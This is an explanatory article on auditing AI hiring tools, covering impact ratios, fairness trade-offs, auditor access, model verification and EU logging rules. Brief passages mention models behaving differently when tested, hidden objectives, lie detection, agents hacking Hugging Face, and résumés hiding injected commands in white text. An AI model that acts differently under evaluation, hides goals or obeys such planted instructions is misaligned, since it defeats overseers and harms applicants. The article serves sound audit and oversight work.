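Dividing applicants into 14 combinations of race and sex quickly produces very small groups. DCWP's example uses a "culture fit" score for 168 applicants. Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's ratio is 0.33. If two more of the 12 women had scored above the median, their ratio would have been about 0.56.

Comparing every group with the most successful one makes this worse, because the most successful group has often been lucky. Suppose the 600 applicants were split into 14 groups of about 43, and the model gave everyone the same 28% chance of passing. The best group would typically have a pass rate near 40% by luck alone, and the worst near 16%. The lowest impact ratio in the published table would then be roughly 0.4, even though the model was fair.

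An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason, the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. A percentage threshold is a poor way to screen out unreliable rates, because a rate's reliability depends on the number of people in the group and hardly at all on their share of the sample. In the culture fit example, the auditor has to include a group of four men because it is 2.4% of the data. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough to reveal a gap of about three percentage points. A minimum number of people would work better, along with a published range of uncertainty for each ratio.

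### Pooled data and missing data

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real people. These records can come from several employers that use the tool. An employer may rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. DCWP does not require the employers in the pool to have hired for similar jobs.

Pooling results across jobs can hide bias. Suppose a vendor's model passes 30% of men and 50% of women for warehouse jobs, and 50% of men and 30% of women for finance jobs. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for each type of job, both pooled pass rates are 40% and the ratio is 1.00, even though the ratio for each type of job is 0.60. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, used a similar example to explain its findings to Dunham.

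Pooling can also create the appearance of bias. Suppose one employer passes half of its applicants and another passes a tenth, and both pass men and women at the same rate. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the first employer, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the second, the pooled pass rates are 42% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

Bommasani and colleagues measured the effect of pooling in 4.2 million applications, submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics, the company criticised for advertising a "third-party audit", had assessed all the applicants with online games to decide whom to recommend. Across all positions, it recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a comfortable ratio of 0.90.

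The researchers then separately examined each position with enough data. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of these positions, and those affected positions had received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group in the affected positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have gone forward.

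Testing hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied a statistical correction to limit their expected share. Without it, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how widespread the problem was, but an investigator looking at a single employer might reasonably use the uncorrected test.

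Pymetrics had tried to prevent this. The outside researchers who examined its code had found that the seven models they inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true because a model that treats groups equally in its training data can treat them unequally when different people apply.

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The missing data could also raise or lower a ratio if applicants who disclose their race fare differently from those who do not.

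The true impact ratio can differ considerably from the published one when some applicants don't state their sex. In the hiring example, suppose another 200 people applied without stating their sex, half were women, and 56 of the 200 passed. If 10 of those 56 were women, the true impact ratio for women would be 0.58. If 46 were women, women would have the higher pass rate, and the ratio for men would be 0.83. The published table would show 0.80 in both cases, with a note that the sex of 200 applicants was unknown.

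New York does not let auditors infer missing race or sex data, for example from names. This avoids misclassifying people, but it means auditors must rely on voluntary answers. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. The published summary must explain where the test data came from, but DCWP does not define "statistically significant". It also does not specify what the test data should look like, so a vendor could supply invented résumés that are nothing like those the employer receives.

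### Whether the score predicts anything

Local Law 144 does not require an audit to test whether a score predicts job performance, so a useless tool can get excellent results. For example, an employer that chose interviewees by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1.00 in any large audit. The omission matters to applicants of every group and in discrimination law, where the employer's defence may depend on the score's connection to the job.

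It can be hard to show that a hiring model's scores identify good workers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of a client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics's database. A model trained this way learns who resembles the existing staff. That may or may not identify good workers, and the study did not test whether it does.

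If auditors knew which applicants would do the job well, they could use more measures of fairness. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses one called the equal opportunity difference, which is the gap between groups in the share of capable people who pass. Equal error rates require both this share and the share of unsuitable people who pass to be the same in each group. Calibration means that people with the same score are equally likely to do well, whichever group they belong to. When the result is only pass or fail, the equivalent is that men and women who pass are equally likely to do well.

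These aims conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who would do well. Suppose 40% of the male applicants and 60% of the female applicants would do well, perhaps because the job advertisement attracted a stronger set of women. A model with equal error rates might give these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well | 160 | 120 |
| Would do well and pass | 120 (75%) | 90 (75%) |
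| Would do badly | 240 | 80 |
| Would do badly but pass | 30 (12.5%) | 10 (12.5%) |
| All who pass | 150 (37.5%) | 100 (50%) |
| Share of passes who would do well | 80% | 90% |

The model makes mistakes at the same rate for men and women, but men have an impact ratio of 0.75, and a pass is less reliable for a man than for a woman.

No adjustment to a useful model can equalize both selection rates and error rates between two groups whose base rates differ. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are capable. Let t be the share of its capable members who pass and f the share of its unsuitable members who pass. The group's selection rate is pt + (1 − p)f. If t and f are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (p₁ − p₂)(t − f). This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, in which case the model does not distinguish capable candidates from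 unsuitable ones.

Among those who pass, the odds of doing well are the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. In the table, t/f is 6 for both groups, so the odds are 4 to 1 for men and 9 to 1 for women. A pass would be equally reliable for both groups only if their base rates were equal or the model never passed an unsuitable person.

An employer could instead select the same share of each group and make a pass equally reliable for both. Suppose 40% of each group passes, and 90% of those who pass would do well. Then 144 of the 160 capable men must pass, but only 72 of the 120 capable women. A New York audit would report a perfect ratio of 1.00, even though a capable man would have a 90% chance of passing and a capable woman only 60%.

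Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved versions of this result in 2016, during the dispute over the COMPAS risk score for defendants. ProPublica had compared error rates for Black and white defendants. The score's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups, which could be true even if ProPublica's figures were also correct.

The mathematics takes the measured base rates as given, which is a large assumption in hiring. If "doing well" means a good rating from a manager who underrates women, the base rates will include the manager's bias, and a model with equal error rates will reproduce it. Selection rates avoid this problem because they do not use performance data. That is a good reason for regulators to start with selection rates, but a weaker reason to rely on them alone.

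### Auditing language models that read résumés

The same calculations work for a résumé screener built on a language model. The auditor can also submit the same résumé to the screener under different names, a test that data on past applicants can't provide. The older field experiments used this method too, but an auditor can now repeat it hundreds of thousands of times.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), several models scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. An audit of 600 real applicants would miss a two-point gap more than nine times out of ten.

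The way an auditor asks a model to assess candidates can change the result. For *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two comparable CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more suitable, then swapped the names and asked again. All 22 models favoured the women across 70 professions. But when the models rated each CV separately, the advantage for women was negligible. Most models also tended to choose whichever candidate came first, so an auditor who always listed the men first would have confused a preference for the first position with a preference for men.

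Realistic detail in the test prompts can also change the result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested whether instructing models to avoid bias would prevent it. The instruction worked in simple prompts but failed once the researchers added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. The researchers reduced the differences to below 2.5% by finding and neutralising the models' internal signals associated with race and sex.

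The three studies used models that have since been replaced, so their figures are a poor guide to any current product. Their results for Black men disagree, which suggests that neither the size nor the direction of a bias carries over reliably from one set-up to another. An auditor should use the employer's own prompt, job description and cut-off, and vary the order of candidates if the model compares them.

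Changing names also measures something narrower than the impact ratio does. The résumé model might ignore names but give lower scores to people with career breaks, which would lower the ratio for women without affecting the name test. The pymetrics games contained no names or other overt signs of race, but the results still differed by race. Conversely, a model could favour women's names just enough to offset a penalty for career breaks, producing a ratio of 1.00 while treating individual men and women unfairly. To separate these effects, an auditor has to run thousands of altered résumés through the exact version of the model that the employer uses.

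## What access an auditor needs

An auditor who wants to run thousands of altered résumés through a model needs at least permission to query it. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that auditors generally want more access, while companies resist because of trade secrets and privacy. How much more an auditor needs depends on the question they are trying to answer.

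### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access, the first three named with terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers documents, source code, training data, deployment details, logs, the developer's own test results and conversations with staff.

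| Access | What it can show about the résumé model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (pass or fail) | Whether a new name or a career break changes the result for the résumés the auditor tries | Which other features matter |
| Queries with scores or written reasoning | How many points a career break costs, even far from the cut-off | Whether the written reasons are the real ones |
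| Weights and internals | Whether the model infers an applicant's sex from other details | Which cut-off the employer uses, and what recruiters do with the scores |
| Documents, data, logs and staff | Whether the training résumés included career breaks, and who changed the cut-off | How the model would score a new résumé |

Auditors can detect bias more easily if they see a model's scores as well as its pass-or-fail decisions. Suppose the model takes two points off every woman's score. An auditor who sees only the decisions would notice this only when the deduction moved a woman from pass to fail, but one who sees the scores would notice it in every pair of résumés that differ only in gender. Written reasoning is less useful than it looks, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their decisions, as Casper and colleagues point out.

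The four kinds of access cannot be ranked in a single order from least to most. The employer, for example, has the logs, the prompts and the cut-off but not the vendor's weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this grey-box access, although Casper and colleagues use that term for a partial view of the model's internals. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators who work inside AI companies for this kind of disclosure.

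Auditors also need enough time, since they might well learn more from a month of queries than from three days with the model's weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time as a separate part of access, along with information about the model. They note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

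### What queries alone can prove

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access. Queries provide evidence about the specific system, work on any type of model and carry less risk than deeper access. The results aren't guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, although the paper claims they are. A system may behave differently when tested, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns, and a vendor could connect the auditor to a different system.

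Casper and colleagues argue against relying on queries, first because there are far too many possible inputs to test. They argue that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing without further assumptions. Assuming random sampling, for example, provides a modest guarantee.

Suppose the model fails a test if changing only the applicant's name moves a résumé across the cut-off. The auditor runs n tests on résumés drawn at random from those the employer receives, and finds no failures. As with the signed reviews, the 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of such a clean result falls to 0.05:

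(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests. At that rate, an employer with a million applicants a year could still have 1,000 failures. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

The limit also applies only to the average applicant. If 0.5% of the résumés come from people leaving the armed forces, a sample of 3,000 will include about 15 of them. Even if all 15 results are clean, the upper limit for this group is about 18%. A model that failed one in ten of these applicants would still produce 15 clean results about a fifth of the time.

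The tests put no limit on the failure rate for uses outside the sample. If the employer starts accepting résumés in French, 3,000 clean tests in English don't show how often the system will fail on the new ones. The tests can also miss deliberate misuse. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction to the model in white text on a white page. If nobody in the sample had tried this, the measured failure rate would be zero, but anyone who learned the trick could cause a failure at will.

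### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues also argue that an auditor who can only query a system cannot examine its parts separately. If the vendor put a filter in front of the résumé model to remove names, the name test would find no bias. But the model could still be biased, and the filter might miss names in email addresses.

They also argue that results depend on who chose the inputs. A developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs for those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. Queries that reveal a failure give little indication of its cause, so the developer may train the model on the failed examples without solving the problem.

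An auditor with access to a model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to guide a search for failures. The auditor can also look for signs that the model represents an applicant's sex internally. Further training can bring out harmful abilities that the developer had suppressed but not removed. Training data and design records help the auditor trace a problem to its source. Casper and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny requires more access, and that readers cannot interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditor had.

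The conclusion is sound, but the point about guarantees supports it less than it seems to. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to analyse the internals of large models thoroughly, so white-box access provides no guarantee either. They also acknowledge that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. The advantage of deeper access is therefore a matter of degree, which researchers can measure.

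Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the number of queries, the access to the model's internals and the size of the auditing network. One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average results in 1,650 simple classifiers. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is a property of the outputs. An auditor who only wants the résumé model's impact ratio should ask for more scores before asking for the weights.

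The results were very different when the developer faked its answers by reporting the model's response to another input. A résumé vendor could do this by answering a query about a woman with the score of a similar man. Auditing networks that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the chance of ranking a random fake above a random genuine answer, which is 0.50 for guessing. Access to the model's raw scores raised the average to about 0.58, and access to its internal layers raised it to about 0.69. That is still poor, though the average includes set-ups with very few queries.

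In a third task, the networks had to detect lies told by four language models. Given access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts, they scored 0.92, slightly better than their 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. But on types of lie absent from their training, even networks with full access averaged only 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the familiar type.

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny and used synthetic data, so the exact figures will not carry over to commercial products. But the broad pattern is plausible and fits an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite. In that experiment, a team with access to a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

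Even with full access to the model, auditors also need access to the organisation. Many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). For example, an auditor could not learn from the résumé model's weights that recruiters never look past the first page of candidates.

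### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies have reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report supported by Google, lists seven security risks, including theft of the model and access that persists after the evaluation ends. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities behind a model's answers can help an outsider work out its size and architecture. People have also used queries to extract training data and copy a model's abilities. The résumé vendor has to consider privacy too, since its training data may contain the career histories of people who never agreed to show them to an auditor.

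Casper and colleagues reply that companies can grant deep access without letting the model leave their servers. An auditor could send tests through an interface that runs them on the model without revealing its weights. Designing such an interface is still an open problem, because some apparently harmless outputs would let the auditor reconstruct the weights. Alternatively, the auditor could develop tests on a mock model with mock data, then have the vendor run them on the real model and data. That would suit the résumé vendor, because applicants' files could stay private.

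Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors with unrestricted access work at a secure site at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, already common in financial auditing, would discourage leaks. Casper and colleagues add that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

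These answers address the theft of weights more convincingly than they address what an auditor may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). One of its sources said that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. Giving auditors access in a secure room does not settle whether they may publish that information.

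On-site access can come with restrictive terms. In an early case, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

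OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot with four outside organisations and a secure on-site environment. Apollo Research's part involved six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

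Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right is valuable because readers can see where evidence is missing. Developers still largely decide how much access to grant, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, though laws such as Illinois's SB 315 may change that.

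### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Even excellent access is of little use if the vendor shows the auditor one model and runs another. This can happen by accident when a vendor releases 300 updates a year. The simplest safeguard is a version identifier, such as "4.2", but staff may forget to change it after an update.

A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is harder to get wrong. It is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The auditor can fingerprint the résumé model's weights and later check whether the files on the vendor's live server have the same fingerprint. The prompt, filters and settings need fingerprints too, because changing any of them can change the scores.

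Matching files do not prove that the server used them to score a particular applicant. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, proposes that the server sign every response and include the registered model's fingerprint. It acknowledges that a compromised server could still run a different model. Such a server might copy the registered fingerprint into its responses.

Secure hardware can close much of this gap. Some processors have an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that can measure the software loaded into it and sign the measurement, a process called attestation. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer sends an encrypted model to this area and the auditor sends encrypted tests. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement that links the model's fingerprint to the result. When the model later answers users, the hardware checks the fingerprint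 again and stops if it does not match. Each user can receive evidence that links the answer to the audit result.

But the prototype tests a compressed copy of the model. If the developer deploys the full version, the audit is only an approximation, and a small difference could matter to an applicant near the cut-off. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) extends attestation to the prompt and scoring rules, and lets an outsider check that the system evaluated the file the applicant submitted. Anyone relying on either scheme has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

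Zero-knowledge proofs could replace some of that trust by letting the vendor prove mathematically that a score came from the model with the registered fingerprint, without revealing the weights. But these proofs take a lot of computation. Charnock and colleagues judge that both zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Some secure hardware arrangements, for example, require all parties to be online at the same time.

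For the résumé model, an auditor could start with a test that takes much less work, running a random sample of past applications through the audited copy and comparing the scores with those the employer recorded. If 59 out of 59 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the copy would reproduce more than 95% of the recorded scores. A screener built on a language model may give slightly different scores each time, so the auditor would need to run each résumé repeatedly and check whether the recorded score falls within the normal range. Either way, the employer must have kept the original résumés and scores, along with the prompt and settings used to produce those scores.

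## What an audit trail must record

An employer that uses AI to score job applicants and keeps the résumés, scores, prompts and settings has most of what an auditor needs to reproduce a score. To explain a rejection, the auditor also needs to know who chose the cut-off, who approved the model and whether anyone looked at the result. The vendor and the employer may each have some of this information, usually in records they made for other purposes.

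A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system produces automatically. The résumé model's log might show that the model returned a score of 81 at 09:12. Technical documentation describes how the vendor designed, built and tested the system. A model card summarises a model's uses and performance, usually as of its release. An audit trail links records like these to one another and to human approvals, so that someone else can work out what happened and who was responsible.

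*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot gives a customer unsuitable mortgage advice. Months later, the bank's risk team wants to know which version was running, with which settings and on whose approval. It finds the information scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads. A model card would not help much, because it describes the model at a single point in time. Engineers' experiment-tracking tools have more detail but often leave out who approved a change and why.

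One way to test an audit trail is to pick a past decision and see whether an outsider can, from the records alone, reconstruct it, identify the system version that made it and name the person answerable for it. The résumé vendor could have a detailed log, thorough documentation and an accurate model card but still fail if, for example, nobody recorded who raised the cut-off. The auditor should choose the decisions at random, since any company can prepare one good example. As with the signed reviews, 59 successes out of 59 would be good evidence that most of the remaining decisions would also pass.

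### What EU law requires

The AI Act's logging rule for high-risk systems will cover hiring software once the postponed duties apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, staff cannot meet this requirement by taking notes, and the lifetime runs until the company retires the system.

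Under Article 12, logs must help people identify when the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification, which is a change that requires a new assessment. They must also help the provider monitor the system after selling it and help the deployer monitor it in use. For example, the résumé vendor might notice from its logs that women's scores had fallen at several customers after an update, and the employer might notice that the model had started to reject nearly everyone.

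For hiring software, Article 12 of the Act prescribes no log format or specific fields (Help Net Security). However, *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system for finding gaps in companies' compliance with the Act, treats six fields as mandatory: a system identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an operator identifier and risk flags. It also checks whether logs identify the system's version. These are sensible things to record, but a vendor that omits one has not necessarily broken the law.

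The three purposes do rule out some logs. A log without version numbers, for example, would be of little use for spotting a substantial modification. But a vendor and a regulator could easily disagree about what else a log must record to serve those purposes.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance. The log must record at least when each use started and ended, the reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the results.

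Even this list omits the software version and the threshold for declaring a match, both of which an auditor would want. It also covers the input data only for searches that produced a match. Suppose the police search for 1,000 faces and get 20 matches. An auditor could check those 20 for false matches, but if the police kept only the minimum, nobody could check the other 980 for people the system missed. There is a good reason not to require this data, since keeping the faces of 980 people who matched nobody would be a serious intrusion.

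Two draft standards would add detail. One, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, sets out when an AI system should write a log entry. Normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight can each trigger one. Entries from normal operation record events such as a software error, an unusual input, or a user's request and its outcome. Monitoring triggers an entry when, for instance, it detects unwanted bias or drift, a gradual change in the data or the model's performance. The draft also separates required from recommended information, sets conditions for giving outsiders access, and includes a sample data structure.

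VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German electrical engineering association, lists the information the draft would require. Much of it concerns errors, including error codes, severity, retries and escalation. The list also includes timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The emphasis on errors would suit a factory robot better than a hiring tool. When the résumé model unfairly rejects someone, the software has worked normally and produces no error code, so the entries on requests and their outcomes matter far more for hiring.

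The other draft, EN 18229-1, is a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Its drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard, so that providers that follow it would be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. According to VDE, it covers changes inside the system, such as its data or performance, and changes outside it, such as new users. It also covers the events deployers need for their own monitoring. Providers would use their risk management to decide which events to log, so they would keep much of the choice that Article 12 leaves open.

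The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft says this flexibility is needed because developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. That is true, but it also means that if nobody foresaw a problem, records are most likely to be incomplete for the first people it harms.

Neither standard was ready when the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Voting on the ISO/IEC draft closed on 10 February 2026, and its European edition is listed for publication in June 2027, less than six months before the duties start to apply to hiring software. EN 18229-1 entered public enquiry in January 2026, according to AgentLair (2026), a company that sells audit logs.

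### A record of one rejection

Suppose the vendor has rebuilt the résumé model on a language model, and the employer has raised its cut-off to 85. A full record for one rejected applicant could look like this:

| Field | Example | Audit question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:12:07 UTC | Which versions and rules applied? |
| Input reference | Application 417, with a fingerprint of the résumé file | What did the model read, and has the file changed since? |
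| Model version | 4.2, with a fingerprint of the weights | Is this the model that the auditor examined? |
| Prompt version | 17 | What instructions did the model receive? |
| Settings | Randomness at zero, name filter on | Can the auditor repeat the score? |
| Score | 81 | What did the model contribute to the decision? |
| Threshold | 85, set by the hiring manager on 1 October | Did the cut-off decide the outcome, and who chose it? |
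| Human reviewer | Recruiter 12, résumé open from 10:30:05 to 10:30:45 | Did a person look at the application? |
| Override | Available, not used | Could the recruiter have changed the result? |
| Reason | "No relevant experience" | Does the explanation fit the résumé? |
| Notice sent | Notice of automated screening on 22 September, rejection on 15 October | Did the applicant hear in time, and from whom? |

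The auditor can use the first five fields and the stored résumé to run the same model again. If the score is 81 again, the auditor can change one thing at a time. If the score rises to 86 whenever the auditor removes a two-year career break, the break kept this applicant from getting an interview, which the auditor could not have learned from the original score alone. Because a language model's scores can vary between runs, the auditor should run both versions of the résumé several times.

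The later fields record who did what. In this example, the hiring manager is answerable for the cut-off, and the recruiter for letting the result stand. If the résumé lists six years in a similar job, the recruiter's reason is wrong, and the auditor can ask about that specific error. A court might still have to decide who was legally responsible.

These records would normally be split between the vendor, which has the model version, the prompt and the score, and the employer, which has the threshold, the recruiter's identity and the notices. Unless both use the same application number, an auditor may be unable to match the vendor's score to the employer's rejection. The applicant's sex and race, which an auditor needs for the impact ratio, should be in a separate file under the same number, so that recruiters do not see them.

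The employer also needs a record of every applicant, including those who got an interview. An auditor with only the rejections could count the women who were rejected but could not calculate the pass rate for women. *ComplianceAtlas* sensibly treats it as a gap when a system logs only a sample of events.

Naming the human reviewer can be hard. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed an open-source tool to trace its calls to language models. The tool helped developers diagnose errors and partly met the requirements of Article 12, but it tracked use by customer organisation, so it could not identify the individual overseeing a result. The explicit duty to log the reviewer's identity applies only to biometric systems, but any employer would need that record to pass the outsider test. To identify individuals, the company would have had to change how people log in, which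 might have conflicted with data privacy.

### The history behind the version number

The record of the rejection includes the model's version, 4.2, but not where that version came from. For that, the audit trail needs lifecycle events, the steps by which the vendor and employer built, approved and changed the system:

| Date | Event | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Data change | The vendor adds 40,000 résumés from a retail chain, and its data manager approves their use |
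| 9 September | Fine-tuning | Engineers train version 4.2 on the new data, starting from version 4.1 |
| 11 September | Evaluation | Women's impact ratio is 0.93 at a cut-off of 70 |
| 14 September | Approval | The vendor's bias reviewer approves the release for cut-offs up to 75 |
| 16 September | Deployment | The vendor moves the employer to version 4.2 |
| 1 October | Settings change | The employer's hiring manager raises the cut-off from 70 to 85 |
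| 14 October | Decision | The model gives applicant 417 a score of 81 |
| 20 October | Rollback | After complaints, the vendor returns the employer to version 4.1 |

Each step in this example looks reasonable on its own, and the problem appears only when the auditor reads them together. The reviewer approved version 4.2 for cut-offs up to 75, but the employer used it at 85. Applicant 417 would have passed at any cut-off the reviewer had approved. Whether the vendor told the employer about the limit matters a great deal, so the trail also needs an entry for any such message.

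The rollback is easy to overlook. An auditor who tested the live system in November would be testing version 4.1. If that version gave the applicant 88, the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model had never been the problem.

Ojewale and colleagues propose a common format for such entries. Each entry records the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. Approvals have their own entries, with the name of whoever decided, the reason and any conditions. There are also separate entries for waivers, in which someone permits an exception to a normal control, and attestations, in which someone vouches for a fact such as a dataset's licence. Every entry also contains a code calculated from the previous entry, which makes later changes detectable.

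They also released a small open-source program for language models. Engineers attach it to their training code, and it records in a file when training starts, the settings, the test results and each saved version. Compliance staff can use a separate command to add approvals, waivers and attestations to the same file. An auditor can then filter the file for every entry about a particular version, such as 4.2.

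A regulator or industry could add rules to the format, such as requiring an approval before any deployment. The auditor could then check all 300 of the résumé vendor's updates with a single search instead of sampling 59. The auditor would still have to test whether the approvals were genuine, because a colleague could type the decision-maker's name into the program.

By default, the program's record of live use is also limited. It stores fingerprints of the request and the response, with an optional short preview. This protects applicants' privacy, and a fingerprint can confirm that a résumé is the one the model read. But nobody can recover a résumé from its fingerprint, so the employer has to store the file separately.

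When two companies share a system, such as an employer and its vendor, neither may want to open its logs to the other. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company publish a signed reference to a log entry, together with a few harmless details such as the version number. The employer's auditor could then confirm, for example, that version 4.2 was approved on 14 September without seeing the vendor's training data.

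The proposal is a demonstration, with no results yet from a working company. Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of how auditors use such trails and whether the trails change anyone's behaviour. They also warn that companies could use the records to monitor workers. The sample record could be used this way, because it records how long recruiter 12 spent on a résumé.

### Agents that act for people

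An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Suppose the hiring manager tells an agent to fill 20 interview slots by Friday. That agent has a second agent score the résumés and a third send the rejections from the human resources department's email account. The email server's log would show only that the department rejected applicant 417.

To reconstruct the rejection, an outsider needs an entry for each tool call (each time an agent used a piece of software), showing what the agent requested and what the tool returned. The entry should identify both the agent and the account it used. It should also record the permission that allowed the step, who granted it, and which agent delegated the work. It should link to the instruction that authorised the step and identify where that instruction came from. An applicant can hide a command in a résumé, and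 if the log doesn't separate the manager's instructions from other text the agent read, an outsider could mistake that command for a legitimate instruction.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a record of this kind for agents that write software. Each session has a log of prompts, written reasoning, tool calls and results. When the work is finished, a signed statement connects the sessions to the result, such as a change to a program, and names the person who owns it. The format has separate fields for the model the user requested and the model that ran, which can differ when a service chooses among versions.

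However, several of the fields an auditor would most want are optional. A valid session log could omit the models, the agent's identity and the parent session, which shows who delegated the work. The final statement can also omit the human reviewers. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for managing and releasing programs. They describe a design but don't report how it performs in use. They acknowledge that a signature proves who signed a record but not that the record is complete or true.

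*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that reconstructing an agent's chain of authorisation is a legal obligation when the agent counts as high-risk under the AI Act. This is an interpretation, since Article 12 does not mention authorisation, but it is hard to see how an employer could monitor the three hiring agents without such a chain. The paper also observes that companies have no shared way to combine evidence when a task passes from one company to another.

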